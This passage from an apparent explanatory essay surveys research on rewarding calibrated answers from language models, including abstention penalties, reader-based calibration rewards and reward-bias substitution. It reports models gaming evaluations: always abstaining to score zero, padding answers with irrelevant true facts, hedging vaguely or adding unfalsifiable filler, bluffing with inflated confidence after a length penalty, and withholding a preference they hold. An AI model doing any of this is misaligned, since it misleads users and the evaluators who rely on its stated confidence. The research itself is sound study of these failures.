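| GPT-5 | 49% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 49% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 46% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Every model scored better at a penalty of 1 when it was told the rule. With one exception, the models also abstained more as the stated stakes rose, whereas the older models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested had hardly reacted. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four newer models still answered too often and scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

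Open rubrics also removed the conflict between accuracy and caution that Kalai and colleagues had found in ordinary tests. With the rubric stated, checking two answers against each other improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, the check led to the better answer rather than an abstention, so a developer could adopt it without losing accuracy.

Comparing the same model under two rubrics also shows how much it withholds. Without a rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 37% of the questions and wrong on about 30%, so it gave no answer to about a third. When told to guess, it got 9 more questions per hundred right. If it answered every question it had previously skipped, about 27% of those guesses were right, so abstaining on them was reasonable at a penalty of 1.

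A model can game one of these tests by always abstaining, which scores 0, the best score at the higher penalties. But it would also score 0 when told to guess, where the four models scored between 0.46 and 0.71, so a fair comparison needs several penalties. More subtly, a developer could train a model to react to the rubric's wording without changing its everyday behaviour.

### Paying for content

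If an evaluator penalizes only false statements, a model can avoid penalties by never committing to an answer. TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions about common misconceptions, counts non-committal replies as truthful, so it separately measures how informative each reply is. A model that answered every question with "I have no comment" would get full marks for truthfulness and none for informativeness.

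Information is harder to measure in a long answer. Counting true claims is not enough, since the model that Chen and colleagues trained padded its answers with correct but irrelevant facts until the researchers also rewarded relevance. Measuring the share of claims that are true has a related weakness.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, compared short biographies written by several versions of one model. To their surprise, a version trained only to imitate paragraphs with statements of confidence got a larger share of its claims right than one trained directly for factual accuracy. They attribute this to its less precise claims, which were still correct and so received full credit. "She won several awards" is more likely to be true than a sentence that names a specific award.

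### Scoring an answer by what readers conclude

Band and colleagues address this with their own reward, which measures how well a paragraph helps a reader predict the answer to a question. After reading the paragraph, the reader receives a question on the same subject and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer.

Suppose a model is 80% sure that Australia's capital is Canberra, and the reader is considering Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Hobart. Suppose also, for the table, that she believes what the model tells her and spreads any remaining probability evenly.

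| What the model writes | Reader's probability for Canberra | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| "It's Canberra." | 99% | −1.15 |
| "I'm 80% sure it's Canberra." | 80% | −0.72 |
| "It's a city in the south-east." | 25% | −1.39 |

The honest hedge scores best and the vague answer worst. A model with no idea which of the four cities was right would have an expected score of −1.39 even if it openly gave them equal odds, so a vague answer would score no worse than an honest one. The reward therefore discourages vagueness only when the model has some information about which answer is right.

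Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in two steps:

1. The model wrote many paragraphs in response to the same request. A second model summarised them and turned the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. Llama then learned to imitate the summaries.
2. Reinforcement learning rewarded paragraphs that led to good forecasts. To save money, small language models took the place of human readers.

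These artificial readers assigned zero probability to any answer not named in the paragraph, so a vague paragraph scored even worse than in the example.

Afterwards, people and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from this model's paragraphs than from those of the model trained for factual accuracy, and these forecasts were about as accurate or more so. The advantage held for science and biomedical questions, which Band and colleagues tested only with simulated readers, and for biographies, which the model had not trained on.

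The reward discourages the model from giving a vague answer in place of a fact the reader needs, but not from adding vague filler around the facts, as one sample biography shows. The biography gives a 75% chance that Rory Byrne, who designs racing cars, was chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and a 50% chance that he designed cars for several others. The only claim it marks as certain is that he had "a profound impact" on Formula 1 cars. A factual question about Byrne's career would be unlikely to test that claim, so the model loses no reward by including it.

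Other methods score the confidence expressed in long answers or measure how an answer's confidence affects a listener. LACIE (Stengel-Eskin et al., 2024) rewards a model according to how confident a simulated listener becomes in its answer. LACIE's calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.12, compared with 0.02 for *Rewarding Doubt*.

Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method, by Zhang and colleagues, that attaches a confidence to every sentence and gives each sentence a log score. Used alone, this score would favour truisms. A sentence that cannot be wrong earns the maximum of 0 at full confidence, whereas a specific claim with a calibrated 80% confidence averages −0.50. A reward based on readers' questions is less vulnerable to this problem, because a truism doesn't help the reader answer them.

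### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Researchers usually fix one fault in a reward model at a time, such as scoring hedged answers too low or vague text too high. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one fault can lead training to exploit another.

Reward models often favour long answers, so the researchers deducted points for length. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters four times each with no deduction, a moderate one and a large one. With the large deduction, answers averaged 170 tokens (words or parts of words), down from 204 with no deduction, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the deduction changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the deduction caused these changes.

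Lamparth and colleagues attribute the bluffing to a length penalty that discourages hedging, and to reward models that already tend to prefer confident text. A model under pressure to be brief can drop its qualifications first. Here the correction produced bluffing, but a correction for overconfidence could just as well produce longer or vaguer answers.

The usual tests of a reward model would not reveal this, because they use a fixed collection of answers, while a model in training produces new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed collection can always tell a successful repair from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. A researcher has to train a model on the repaired reward, or use the reward to choose among many of a model's answers, and then measure what else has changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking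 at least length, confidence and flattery.

None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough information to confirm success by this standard. They also re-tested the method that Fein and colleagues had used against the bias towards plain wording, this time on length, and it still improved the chosen answers with four of five reward models.

### When nobody can check the answer

Most of these designs need an evaluator who eventually learns the right answer. Some questions can't be checked today but can be checked later. A forecast comes true or fails, and an experiment like the one on genes gives a result, so evaluators can use a proper scoring rule for both after a delay.

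For other questions, a developer might use a judge to grade answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest extending their method to language-model judges or to reward models trained on human preferences, but they have not tried it. The model would then learn to predict whether the judge will approve an answer, which indicates correctness only as far as the judge is accurate. A model trained with RLCR would score best by confidently repeating the judge's mistakes, and its calibration would look excellent when measured against the judge's verdicts.

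How often a model repeats a claim across drafts can also substitute for an answer key. The first step of Band and colleagues' training used this frequency to derive the model's statements of confidence. On the biographies, a model trained only on that step was better calibrated than the models that expressed no confidence. But this method assigns high confidence to a misconception that the model repeats in every draft.

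The approach with the most evidence is to train on questions with known answers and rely on the habit carrying over to other questions. RLCR more than halved the calibration error on unfamiliar subjects, and *Rewarding Doubt* helped with medical questions but not with common-sense ones. All of these tests used questions with known answers, because researchers needed them to measure calibration. Researchers don't know whether the habit carries over to requests for career advice or a judgement of an essay.

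Even when a request has no single right answer, an evaluator can notice when a reply avoids the question. For example, evaluators could follow Anthropic's instruction to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones without a reference answer. Hörner and Onuchic's rule of favouring the more extreme of two equally credible answers might also help, though so far it is only a theoretical result.

An evaluator could also ask a follow-up question. If a model calls two job offers "both attractive in different ways" but picks the same one every time a user presses it, the model withheld a preference in its first reply, and the evaluator can penalize that reply without knowing which job is better. The model might then learn to stay vague under pressure too, so the evaluator would have to reward a definite choice in the follow-up, which risks rewarding choices the model has no grounds for.
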